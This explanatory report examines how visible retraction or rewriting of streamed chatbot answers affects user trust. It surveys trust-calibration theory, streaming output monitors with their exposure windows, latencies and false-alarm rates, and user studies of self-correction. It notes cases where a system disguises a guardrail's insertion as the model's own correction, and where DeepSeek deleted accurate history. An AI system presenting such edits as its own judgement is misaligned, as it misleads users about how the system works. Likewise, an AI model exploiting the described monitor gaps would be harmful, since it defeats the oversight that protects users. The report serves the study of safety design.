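# How users' trust responds when an AI visibly retracts or rewrites its own answer

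## What a visible revision is, and what it means to trust an AI rightly

A visible revision is any change that the user sees an AI make to something it has already shown. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece while the model is still producing it. This spares the user a wait, but it also puts text on the screen before the whole answer has been checked. If the text turns out to be wrong or to break the provider's rules, the system can only take it back in front of the user.

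Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how often an adult may take a certain painkiller. (The drug and the figures are invented.) The chatbot starts to stream an answer that recommends two tablets every two hours, when the safe interval is six hours. The text changes four seconds later.

In a deletion, the sentence disappears and a notice usually takes its place, perhaps saying that the chatbot cannot help with this topic. The parent has no dose on the screen but may still remember the wrong one. In a rewrite, "two hours" turns into "six hours", and a parent who looked away for those four seconds will never know about the first figure. In an appended correction, the wrong sentence stays and a later one explains that the interval should have been six hours. The four seconds are the exposure window, the time between text appearing and its retraction. Retraction here means taking back something already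 shown, whether by deletion or in words. A retraction can also be a mistake. If the chatbot had given six hours at the start and then withdrawn it, that would have been a false retraction.

When users asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, it began typing out information, then deleted it and displayed a stock message that the question was beyond its scope, according to *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025). When users asked about the Uyghurs, it wrote whole paragraphs before replacing them with the same message. An output check, a separate program that inspects the answer, can cut text off like this, and *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes one that checks the text as it streams. If the deleted history was accurate, these were false retractions. A user who sees text vanish cannot tell from that alone whether it was false,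 dangerous or merely unwelcome to the provider.

Two other events resemble a visible revision but should be kept separate from it. One is a refusal before any text appears. If the chatbot declines from the outset to discuss doses, the parent has read nothing that could be taken back. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers. This is evidence about how people feel when they get no answer, which may differ a good deal from how they feel when they lose one halfway through.

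The other is a reversal that the user prompted. The parent types "Are you sure?" and the chatbot offers a different interval. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, asked five models that question after each had answered a set of maths problems. On solvable problems, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Phi-4 kept at least 97% of their right answers. Mistral-7B kept 63.8% and a small DeepSeek model kept 56.6%, so a reversal under questioning may only show that the model is easily swayed. Nor does keeping an answer mean it is right, since GPT-4o and Phi-4 also kept more than 70% of their wrong answers. The user also doubted the answer before it changed, so any later loss of trust combines that doubt with the new evidence. With a visible revision, the change on the screen may be the user's first sign of trouble.

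### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Most research on trust in AI takes its terms from older work on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineering researchers Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a chatbot means whether the user accepts, checks or ignores the answer.

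In Lee and See's account, experience and information form beliefs, and beliefs shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust feeds an intention to rely on something, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own judgement can interfere along the way. The parent may distrust the chatbot but follow it because the pharmacy has closed, or trust it but still read the leaflet because it is lying on the table. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) restates the distinction for chatbots and warns against treating observed dependence as a measure of trustworthiness. In the *PaperTrail* (2026) experiment, an interface for checking a chatbot's claims lowered users' trust without significantly changing their reliance.

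Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, which is high where the system is capable and low where it is not. They describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours because its crew did not step in when the navigation system failed. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. Trust that exceeds a system's capability tends to produce over-reliance, where people accept wrong answers. A chatbot user whose trust falls too low may disengage, using the AI less or ignoring correct answers after a bad experience.

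Calibration in this sense concerns the overall level of trust, and Lee and See add two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a user's trust changes when performance gets better or worse. A user with poor resolution trusts a chatbot's best and worst work about equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. After seeing the dose change, a parent with high specificity would become warier of the chatbot's numbers about medicines but still trust it to shorten an email, while one with low specificity would trust everything it produced less.

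A visible revision can affect trust in several ways. Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation: what it achieves, how it works, and why its designers built it. The wrong dose is unfavorable evidence about what the AI achieves. The correction may reassure the parent about how it works, because some process evidently catches errors. An unexplained deletion could raise doubts about the designers' purpose, especially if the parent suspects the provider of hiding something. Some of these effects would raise trust and others would lower it, and the theory doesn't predict which will be strongest.

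Surveys often record only the level of trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked German-speaking users about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that chatbots produce. 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. Those whose trust had not changed might have been sceptical from the start, or might have learned nothing. One participant trusted the chatbot fully when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This is prudent, but the participant was adjusting trust to the stakes, and the chatbot may be no less reliable on serious questions than on trivial ones.

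### Counting reliance on ten answers

To find out whether people rely on an AI appropriately, researchers have to know which of its answers were right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems in sequence. For each one, the participant decided alone, saw the AI's advice, decided again, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI. The researchers counted only the cases where the participant and the AI disagreed at first, since a participant who already agreed shows no sign of relying on the advice. In these cases, they measured over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that participants switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that participants did not switch to.

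When doctors making diagnoses had high trust in the AI, they accepted 26% of its mistakes, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When they had low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Chatbot users seldom write down their own answer before asking, so two simpler measures suit them: the share of wrong answers they accept and the share of right answers they reject. In an invented example, two users ask a chatbot the same ten questions and get identical answers, six right and four wrong. User A's version never visibly revises anything, while User B has seen the chatbot correct two small mistakes earlier in the conversation. Each user rates their trust in every answer from 0 to 10 and accepts those rated 6 or above.

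| Answer | In fact | A's trust | A accepts? | B's trust | B accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 8 | Yes | 9 | Yes |
| 2 | Right | 7 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | Wrong | 3 | No | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | Right | 8 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | Right | 4 | No | 7 | Yes |
| 6 | Wrong | 6 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| 7 | Right | 7 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| 8 | Wrong | 2 | No | 7 | Yes |
| 9 | Right | 8 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
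| 10 | Wrong | 3 | No | 5 | No |

User A accepts one of the four wrong answers (25%) and rejects one of the six right ones (about 17%). User B accepts three of the four wrong answers (75%) and rejects none of the right ones. A therefore judges eight of the ten answers correctly, and B judges seven correctly.

B's average trust is still higher, at 7.6 against 5.6. If a rating of 6 means expecting the chatbot to be right six times in ten, A's average nearly matches the chatbot's actual record and B's is too high. B's resolution is also worse, because B trusts right answers only 1 point more than wrong ones on average (8.0 against 7.0), while A trusts them 3.5 points more (7.0 against 3.5). A company that looked only at average trust would conclude that the visible corrections had worked.

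An experiment with a different kind of display found something similar. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against treating a model's intermediate text as human-like thinking, reports a study by Palod and colleagues of people who could not check the answers themselves. Seeing the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, raised their trust whether or not the answer was correct, and made them more likely to accept wrong answers than seeing the answer alone did.

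Both measures are needed. A third user who rejected all ten answers would show no over-reliance but would throw away six good answers. Even together, the measures miss part of disengagement, because a user who stops using the chatbot for good has no further answers to accept or reject. Detecting this requires a record of whether people come back.

### Three views, and how much direct evidence there is

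Users tend to rely heavily on chatbots from the start. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance was 83% from the first trial, and the paper concludes that people need feedback about a system's failures before they rely on it less. A visible revision is a kind of feedback that users get without asking. There are three views of how it affects their trust.

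- It keeps trust that is deserved, because the user learns that the answer was wrong and that the system catches at least some of its errors.
- It creates trust that is not deserved, because the user takes the sight of a correction as a sign that everything left on the screen is sound.
- It drives users away, because they remember that the chatbot contradicted itself and forget that it ended up right.

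Each view predicts a different pattern in the two measures. If the first is correct, users will accept fewer wrong answers and still accept the right ones. If the second is correct, users will behave like User B. If the third is correct, users will reject more right answers or stop asking.

Searches up to December 2026 found no controlled experiment that deleted or rewrote a wrong or harmful answer during streaming and then measured trust or reliance. The closest is a pilot study. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) compared a chatbot that visibly deleted, inserted and replaced words as it typed with one that only hesitated and one that did neither. The edits were random and cosmetic, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Only 11 of the 20 participants supplied usable data, and they did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. Six of the 11 preferred the self-editing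 version. It scored slightly higher than the plain one for competence (3.8 against 3.5 out of 5), but the differences were not statistically significant. The abstract mentions improved trustworthiness, but none of the listed rating scales measured trust. One participant found the rewriting "creepy", and another wanted the intermediate text hidden. This evidence is too weak to favour any of the three views.

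The rest of the evidence is indirect, and some of it concerns corrections appended outside streaming. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had a chatbot make a false health claim, and 120 participants later received a correction from the same chatbot, a second chatbot or a web page. The error was substantive, but it stood for several minutes, and no group went without a correction. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) studied customer service agents who fixed a typing error in the next message. Such an error, for example a misspelt "help", is much less serious than a wrong dose. Participants found these agents more human and, in some of the studies, more helpful. People in a pilot survey had expected customers to be put off, which is a reason to be cautious about guesses in this area.

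Experiments on displayed reasoning are similar in another way, because users also see text that may conflict with the final answer. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did not test corrections, but some of its 68 participants volunteered that they liked seeing an AI correct itself, while others grew wary when the reasoning and the answer did not match. Studies of AI advice, like the one with doctors, measure reliance well, but nothing changes on the screen. Research on refusals covers safety interventions that users notice, but there is no exposure window.

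The evidence on deletion in real products is mostly complaints. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romantic relationships with chatbots, includes users who objected to filters removing content. Few of those troubled by opaque moderation thought it reason enough to leave, though forum posts cannot show how many others left without posting. The boldest claim that visible revision drives users away comes from a practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *The Output Commitment Problem* (2026). In its example, a model replaces its answer with a better one after three sentences, and the user closes the tab. The post describes this as a common failure in AI products but reports no experiment.

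## How text on the screen comes to be withdrawn or rewritten

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the user's request and the tokens already written, then adds it to the end. It cannot remove or change earlier tokens. Once it has written "every two hours", those words influence what follows, and the model can correct them only by writing more.

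Text leaves the screen only when a part of the system other than the model removes it. A visible revision can happen in four ways. The model can append a correction. An output check can stop the answer, and the application then deletes or replaces the text. A check can report a problem to the model, which continues as though it had found the problem itself. Finally, the system can regenerate the whole output and overwrite the old version.

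### The model appends a correction

Suppose the chatbot has told the parent to take two tablets every two hours, and then says that the daily limit is eight tablets (also an invented figure). The model computes its next tokens from a text that now contradicts itself, since the fifth dose would exceed the limit. It may continue with "Correction: the interval should be six hours", or it may continue without correcting the error. If it does correct the error, the exposure window lasts as long as the model took to reach the correction.

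A model can also begin to help and then write that it would rather not. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Handle streaming refusals*, distinguishes this from a stop by a classifier, which checks the output and sorts it into permitted and forbidden text. The classifier's stop comes with a signal that the application can act on. The model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the application has no cue to delete anything, and the earlier text stays.

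### An output check stops the answer

The application sends the model's text to the output check as it arrives. If the check finds a violation, the system stops the answer and signals the application, which then has to handle the text already on the screen.

Suppliers of these checks mostly leave that decision to the application's developer. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a guide to its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, warns that offending text may already have reached the user and that the calling application must deal with it. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, which covers OpenAI models on the Azure cloud service, recommends redacting the offending text. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* tells developers to revoke the harmful text or replace it with a preset response. Two chatbots with the same model and the same check could therefore differ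 in what they show users, with one leaving half a sentence on the screen and the other removing the whole answer. From the outside, DeepSeek's switch to a stock message resembles the preset response.

The signal also affects how much text disappears. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude" and the first words stream normally. The filter then reports protected material somewhere in a range of nearly 1,000 characters, and the stream ends. An application that deleted the whole range would remove almost everything the user had seen. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a finer check that labels every token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Qwen3Guard-Stream* explains how software can turn those labels into exact character positions, so an application could black out only a few words.

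### A check's objection becomes the model's own words

January Labs' *Guardrails*, the documentation for a programming library, describes the third route. A developer writes a rule in advance, and a sentence to use when an answer breaks it. The rule checks each fragment of the stream and can pass it, stop the answer for good, or fail it. When a fragment fails, the library interrupts the stream, adds the prepared sentence to the text so far, and saves the result as the model's message. The user sees the sentence appear in the answer. The model then continues from there, with up to three retries by default.

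The developer, not the model, wrote the "I" in the sample sentence that begins "I should not provide this information". For the painkiller, a rule might reject any interval shorter than four hours and insert "That interval is too short. Let me correct it." A fixed rule would have caught the error, but it would look to the parent as if the model had noticed its own mistake. The system would still miss any error that nobody had written a rule for. Lee and See counted knowledge of how a system works among the grounds for trust, and the display would give the parent a false idea of how this one works.

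Anthropic also lets an answer continue after a check has stopped it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can name a second Claude model to take over if a classifier stops the first mid-stream. The second model continues from the partial text, which remains valid, and a marker records which model declined and which one continued. If the developer hasn't named a second model, Anthropic tells them to discard the partial answer. If the application asked for the complete answer instead of a stream, the system drops the partial text and the second model starts again, so the user never sees text withdrawn.

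According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users of the company's own apps see a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that answered. If a user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

### The system computes its output again

Live captions and translations change for a different reason. The speaker hasn't finished the sentence, so the first version is partly a guess. *Re-translation Strategies for Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2019) studies a system that translates the current sentence from scratch whenever the speech recogniser supplies more words, replacing the previous translation. Overwriting is normal for this system and doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

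Their example is a German sentence whose main verb comes at the end:

| Time | German recognised so far | English on the screen | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Neue Arzneimittel könnten | New Medicines | 0 |
| 3.5 s | Neue Arzneimittel könnten Eierstockkrebs | New Medicines may be ovarian cancer | 0 |
| 4.2 s | Neue Arzneimittel könnten Eierstockkrebs verlangsamen | New Medicines may slow ovarian cancer | 3 |

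Erasure is the number of shown tokens that the system must delete to produce the next version. To calculate it, take the length of the old version and subtract the length of the opening that both versions share:

erasure = length of old version − length of shared opening

At 4.2 seconds the old version has six tokens and shares the first three, "New Medicines may", with the new version, so the erasure is 6 − 3 = 3. "Ovarian cancer" counts as erased even though it comes back, because the measure treats everything from the first changed word onwards as deleted.

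Normalized erasure is the total erasure divided by the length of the final version. Here it is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, or one deleted token for every two in the final version.

The same calculation works for a chatbot if each word counts as a token. If "Take two tablets every two hours" becomes "Take two tablets every six hours", the first four words stay the same, so the erasure is 2 and the normalized erasure is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. If the notice "I cannot help with this" replaces the whole sentence, the erasure is 6 and the normalized erasure is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2. Erasure measures how much text is removed, regardless of how much the change matters, so an appended correction has an erasure of zero however serious the mistake.

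When Arivazhagan and colleagues translated TED talks from English into German, their basic system had a normalized erasure of 2.11, meaning it deleted about two tokens for every one it kept. They then biased each new translation towards the previous one and hid the last five tokens of any unfinished sentence, where most of the flicker occurs. Normalized erasure fell to 0.12. The translations still lagged about 4.1 seconds behind the speaker, and their score on BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one, fell only from 20.40 to 20.17. Without the bias, hiding ten tokens left normalized erasure at 0.53 and increased the lag to almost six seconds.

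Much of the rewriting in live translation is therefore avoidable. The researchers describe this flicker as potentially irritating, but they measured only the text, not readers' reactions.

### Holding text back or showing it first

A provider can prevent many visible revisions by holding text back until it passes a check, but this makes the user wait longer. In a test reported in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average when the system showed text before checking it. When the system checked the complete answer before showing anything, the average wait was 3.68 seconds and the longest was 7.4 seconds.

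NVIDIA's toolkit checks the complete answer unless a developer turns streaming on. With streaming on, the toolkit by default shows text before checking it. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, it then checks chunks of 200 tokens and carries over 50 tokens from one chunk to the next, which helps it catch a violation that spans two chunks. NVIDIA says that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the check more context for detecting hallucinations, while chunks of 128 are faster but more likely to miss something spread over several chunks.

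Microsoft holds text back by default and releases it in chunks after they pass its content filter. Its alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, shows all text immediately and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. Microsoft suggests the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the faster mode for uses such as creative writing assistants. Amazon offers the same choice and also holds text back by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

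By default, OpenAI's toolkit for developers waits for every check to finish before showing the answer. With streaming on, the checks run while the answer is being displayed, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content "may briefly appear". OpenAI recommends streaming only for low-risk applications.

OpenAI often holds text back in riskier cases on its own services. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may delay streaming for a user who seems to be breaking its policies. If the check fails, no tokens appear. ChatGPT also delays some answers on biology and cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. An earlier version of that article gives the notice that users may see: "This content can't be shown". But for organisations whose data it does not retain, OpenAI may send a policy error in the middle of a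 stream.

Holding text back to check it doesn't rule out a later retraction, because a passage can look harmless until the next one arrives. Alibaba Cloud's method checks text before displaying it, either in batches of a fixed number of characters or with a sliding window, which re-examines recent text along with each new piece. Its instructions still cover withdrawing text that has already appeared.

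*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a translation system with the same two stages. The system holds back the first 64 characters and checks them for known faults, such as a model copying out its hidden instructions. If it finds none, it shows the text and lets the rest stream. It checks the whole passage at the end and replaces it if that check fails. Yu calls text "committed" only after the final check, so readers may see text that the system still treats as provisional. In four test cases with faulty openings, the short wait kept all 235 faulty characters off the screen. Yu wrote these cases by hand to test the program's logic, so they cannot show how often real translations go wrong.

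Yu's system can also hand an interrupted translation to another model, which continues from the last part that the system can match to the source. An early version sometimes matched a sentence to the wrong place, so the translation looked continuous but left out a sentence of the original. A rewrite that the reader barely notices can therefore introduce a new error.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose holding text back by one sentence as a compromise. The check examines each sentence while the model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Across five sets of test conversations, the check caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. The wait is short, but when the check first flags an answer at its fourth sentence, the user has already seen three.

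### How much a user reads before the check

Suppose an application shows text before checking it, and runs an instant check every 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The user starts at the first word and reads 240 words a minute, or 4 words a second.

| Output speed | Time until the check | Words on the screen | Words read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 tokens a second | 200 ÷ 133 = 1.5 s | 150 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 |
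| 13 tokens a second | 200 ÷ 13 = 15.4 s | 150 | 15.4 × 4 = about 62 |

The speeds are assumptions chosen to show the range. With the fast model, 150 words can vanish when the user has read only six. But six words may be enough to convey a dose. If the answer opened with "Take two tablets every two hours", a parent would have just finished reading that sentence. With the slow model, the parent would have read the dose and about nine times as many words after it.

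These figures give the exposure window for the first word of the chunk. A word near the end appears just before the check, so its window is close to zero. A steady reader also falls behind the text. At 13 tokens a second, the second check comes after about 31 seconds, when the user has read 123 words and hasn't yet reached the second chunk. Under these assumptions, the user reads unchecked text only in the first chunk. They could also read unchecked text in later chunks if they skipped ahead to look for a number, or if the model slowed to about 5 tokens a second, which would let them keep pace and read nearly every word before it was checked.

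How long the check takes matters much less. Alibaba Cloud offers a service for developers who want each segment checked in under 100 milliseconds. This user would read less than half a word in that time. A provider has to check less text at a time, more often, to shorten the exposure window substantially.

### Judging an unfinished answer

A check that works well on complete answers may do badly on fragments. *From Judgment to Interference* measured this with macro F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a check misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones. A check built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.75 on complete answers. It scored 78.60 when applied to the growing text after every token, mainly because it stopped so many harmless answers.

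Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, was trained on 29,000 pairs of requests and answers with labels on individual words. To create the labels, the researchers had a language model mark harmful sentences, then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and ignored words such as "of". They also trained the monitor to classify the complete answer, under a rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. This taught it to connect early words with whether the full answer would be harmful. In use, it scores each new token and stops the answer when the number of harmful tokens reaches a limit.

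The three sizes of the monitor scored between 95.64 and 97.91, about as well as checks run on the finished answer. The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, or about 90 words into a 500-word answer, and caught more than 80% of them within the first 30% of their tokens.

When the limit on harmful tokens is higher, the monitor stops fewer answers. As the researchers raised the limit, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low limit for children's services and a higher one for customer service, where needless interruptions would annoy people.

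In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) built StreamGuard, a check that predicts how harmful the rest of a text is likely to be. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a check that looks for the first unsafe words may pass it. To train StreamGuard, the researchers had four language models continue each opening four times. A separate safety model scored each of the 16 continuations from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and StreamGuard was trained to predict the average. In use, it needs only one estimate per token, but it may have learned the safety model's mistakes.

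The researchers tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked where the unsafe content began. An intervention counted as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence, so most of an unsafe sentence could already have appeared. StreamGuard intervened on time for 92.6% of the answers, late for 2.5%, and never for 4.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. In the checks the researchers timed, each decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds.

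StreamGuard also flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless answers chosen because they resemble harmful ones. In a product, even this small rate could produce many false retractions, because harmful answers are likely to be rare. If 100 of every 10,000 answers were harmful, a check that caught 95% of them and flagged 4.5% of the rest would stop 95 harmful answers and about 446 harmless ones. Roughly four in five of its retractions would be false. The rate on everyday conversations is probably lower, since the test set was unusually hard, but even at 1%, about half of the retractions would be false.

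A stricter limit on false alarms also tends to delay the check. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) used the same 813 unsafe answers and found that Qwen3Guard-Stream had a median delay of 7 tokens when false alarms were limited to 5% of safe answers, and 17 tokens when the limit was 1%. The delay for the researchers' own check, ToRA, rose from 5 tokens to 8.3. At 13 tokens a second, all these delays are under a second and a half. ToRA caught 83.6% of the unsafe answers at the 5% limit.

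These studies ran the checks on collections of text without users, so they show how quickly a system could intervene but not how people would interpret it. The checks looked for harmful content, so they may miss a wrong dose in a calm, helpful sentence, which would take a fact check to catch. A check that forecasts harm, like StreamGuard, can also stop an answer before anything harmful has appeared. If the application then deletes the text, the user sees a harmless sentence vanish and could easily mistake a justified stop for a false retraction.

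## The view that visible revision keeps trust that is deserved

A visible correction shows users that the system made a mistake and that it can catch its mistakes. Sen and Lee, who recommend that social chatbots repair their own errors visibly, think that showing this ability can outweigh showing the mistake. If a chatbot never corrects itself, users cannot tell whether it makes no mistakes or fails to catch any of them.

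### Why a correction might limit the damage

Part of the argument comes from attribution theory, which the psychologist Bernard Weiner set out in 1985. It holds that people judge a failure by the cause they assign to it. They are more forgiving of an external, temporary cause, such as incomplete information, than of an internal, lasting one, such as incompetence. The parent could attribute the wrong dose to a slip or to the chatbot having no knowledge of medicines. The correction makes the second explanation less likely, because a chatbot with no knowledge of the drug could hardly have supplied the right interval. A slip gives the parent less reason to doubt the next answer.

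This reasoning works for a rewrite or an appended correction, because both show the parent the right dose. A deletion gives the parent no evidence that the chatbot could produce it. Even a rewrite could lower trust if the parent concludes that a chatbot able to produce the right dose was careless to show the wrong one first.

The argument also relies on the idea that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, which Nass, Steuer and Tauber proposed in the 1994 paper *Computers Are Social Actors*. People who correct themselves tend to gain credibility, and Sen and Lee expected the same for chatbots. Self-correction is also the normal way to fix a mistake in conversation. *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction* (Cuadra, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes research by the linguist Emanuel Schegloff and his colleagues, who found that speakers correct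 themselves far more often than listeners correct them, and often before the listener can reply. A chatbot that appends a correction within the same answer follows this pattern closely. Deleting text has no counterpart in speech, because a speaker cannot remove a sentence the listener has already heard.

The case for visible revision is stronger for failures of competence, such as getting a fact wrong, than for failures of integrity, such as dishonesty, a distinction Sen and Lee draw on. After a failure of competence, such as the wrong dose, the best way to repair trust is to show that one can find and fix the problem. When DeepSeek deleted its paragraphs about the Uyghurs, users had more reason to doubt the provider's honesty than the model's knowledge. Proof that the system was good at catching such text would have made that doubt worse.

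### A chatbot that corrected its own health advice

Sen and Lee tested the argument with a chatbot called Drew, introduced to participants as friendly and interested in getting to know them. Drew first made small talk, asking about favourite dishes and saying it liked Italian food. It then turned to health and made one false statement, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who cannot fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the statement on a 7-point scale. After more small talk, they received the correction and rated their belief again.

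The researchers assigned 40 people to each source of correction: Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a web page. Participants then rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise from 1 to 7.

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

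All three corrections worked about equally well on the false belief, with no statistically significant differences between them. Drew's ratings were significantly higher when Drew made the correction, by 0.7 to 0.8 points. That is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect.

Sen and Lee suggest that people who see a self-correction first infer honesty, then reinterpret the error as a good-faith mistake, and then expect better answers in future. The participants' comments fit this theory well. One thought that Drew's willingness to check its own claims made it appear more honest, and another concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources". In the group that heard from Dr. Kerry, one participant decided that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a wish to lie. Sen and Lee collected the comments in a questionnaire at the end, so the comments can show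 that people had these thoughts but not the order in which they had them.

The relationship with the chatbot also seemed to matter. When Drew made the correction, people who had disclosed more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero for the other two sources. Someone who asks a chatbot about a painkiller usually hasn't built such a relationship with it, so this part of the result may not apply to them.

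### What the experiment can and cannot show

The paper's main claim is that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. The design cannot establish this, because every group saw a correction and participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only once, at the end. If Drew would have scored 6.0 without the error, self-correction lowered trust by about 0.4 points and the other corrections lowered it by about 1.2. If Drew would have scored 5.0, self-correction raised trust. The results do show that participants trusted Drew more after it corrected itself than after someone else corrected it. Sen and Lee acknowledge that some people in the self-correction group did not fully regain their earlier trust.

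Drew may also have earned its higher ratings by explaining the correction well rather than by admitting a mistake. The correction was a short discussion in which the participant gave reasons for believing the claim, heard evidence against it, and reflected on the answer. Leading this discussion was a chance to look knowledgeable. Dr. Kerry, who had made no error, scored 5.59 for expertise after leading it, and Drew scored 5.52. A group in which Drew corrected someone else's claim would help to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the admission.

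The number of participants is also inconsistent. Sen and Lee report recruiting 120 people, but their main tests have 99 within-group degrees of freedom, which with three groups means they analysed 99 + 3 = 102. The correlations and p-values they report are consistent with groups of about 33, 33 and 36. Sen and Lee do not explain what happened to the other 18 people. If they dropped out at random, the result is only a little less precise, but if people who disliked Drew's correction were more likely to leave, the self-correction group would look more trusting than it should.

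The correction in the experiment was closest to an appended one, although Drew made it in a later turn, after a change of subject. Drew also made only one error, and Sen and Lee say they don't know whether self-correction would still work after repeated mistakes. They cite a study of robots by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after several failures.

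### Comparing a corrected error with one left alone

Cuadra and colleagues' experiment includes the groups that Sen and Lee's lacks. They asked 101 university students to give Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, four tasks, such as sending a message and playing relaxing music. For some students Alexa made mistakes, such as playing heavy metal instead. It then either carried on or asked, "You don't seem pleased. Did I get that wrong?" and corrected the mistake. For other students Alexa made no mistakes, but it still asked one group of them the question. The researchers scripted all of this and told the students to imagine that Alexa could see their faces.

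The main measure combined how successful, efficient and free of frustration the students felt. Students who saw Alexa repair its errors scored 2.3 standard deviations higher than those who saw it ignore them, a very large difference. But they still scored 1.4 standard deviations lower than students who met no errors. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that an assistant that repaired its mistakes would score higher than a flawless one.

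Needless repair also did harm. Students who heard the question when nothing was wrong scored 0.9 standard deviations below those who never heard it, and they found Alexa more anxious. Eight of the 30 in this group reported that Alexa had made and repaired mistakes. A false retraction could likewise persuade users that a correct answer had been wrong, although Alexa only questioned its response and didn't withdraw it.

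The experiment concerned speech, and it measured how people felt about the interaction, not whether they trusted the assistant. The mistakes were also obvious. Anyone who asks for relaxing music can hear that heavy metal is wrong, so the students learned nothing new about Alexa's reliability from its repair. The parent who asked about a dose, however, did not know the answer. If the chatbot does not correct its mistake, the parent may never find out, and their trust will stay the same. A correction in that case will probably lower trust compared with silence, and it should, because the earlier trust depended on not knowing about the mistake. A provider that compared trust ratings with and without visible corrections could therefore see lower ratings with corrections even if they helped users.

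### Why correcting a typing error is different

Bluvstein and colleagues also compared corrected errors with uncorrected ones. Their research involved 3,399 participants across seven experiments and a pilot survey. In one experiment, an agent asked 518 people personal questions in a chat. One version of the agent typed "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking", and corrected each in its next message. A second version left the errors alone, and a third made none. The errors made the agent seem more human only when it corrected them. On a 7-point scale of humanness, the self-correcting version scored 4.07, compared with 3.50 for the version that left its errors and 3.45 for the error-free version.

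Bluvstein and colleagues think a correction suggests a mind that is monitoring the conversation and cares how it comes across. Corrections do less to make an agent seem human when people know it is a chatbot, as they usually do. In an experiment with 386 people, a corrected typing error raised the humanness score from 3.14 to 4.97 when participants hadn't been told what the agent was, but only from 2.53 to 3.25 when they knew it was a chatbot. Participants also expected the self-correcting agent to be more helpful, by about half a point on average, and this effect didn't depend significantly on what they had been told.

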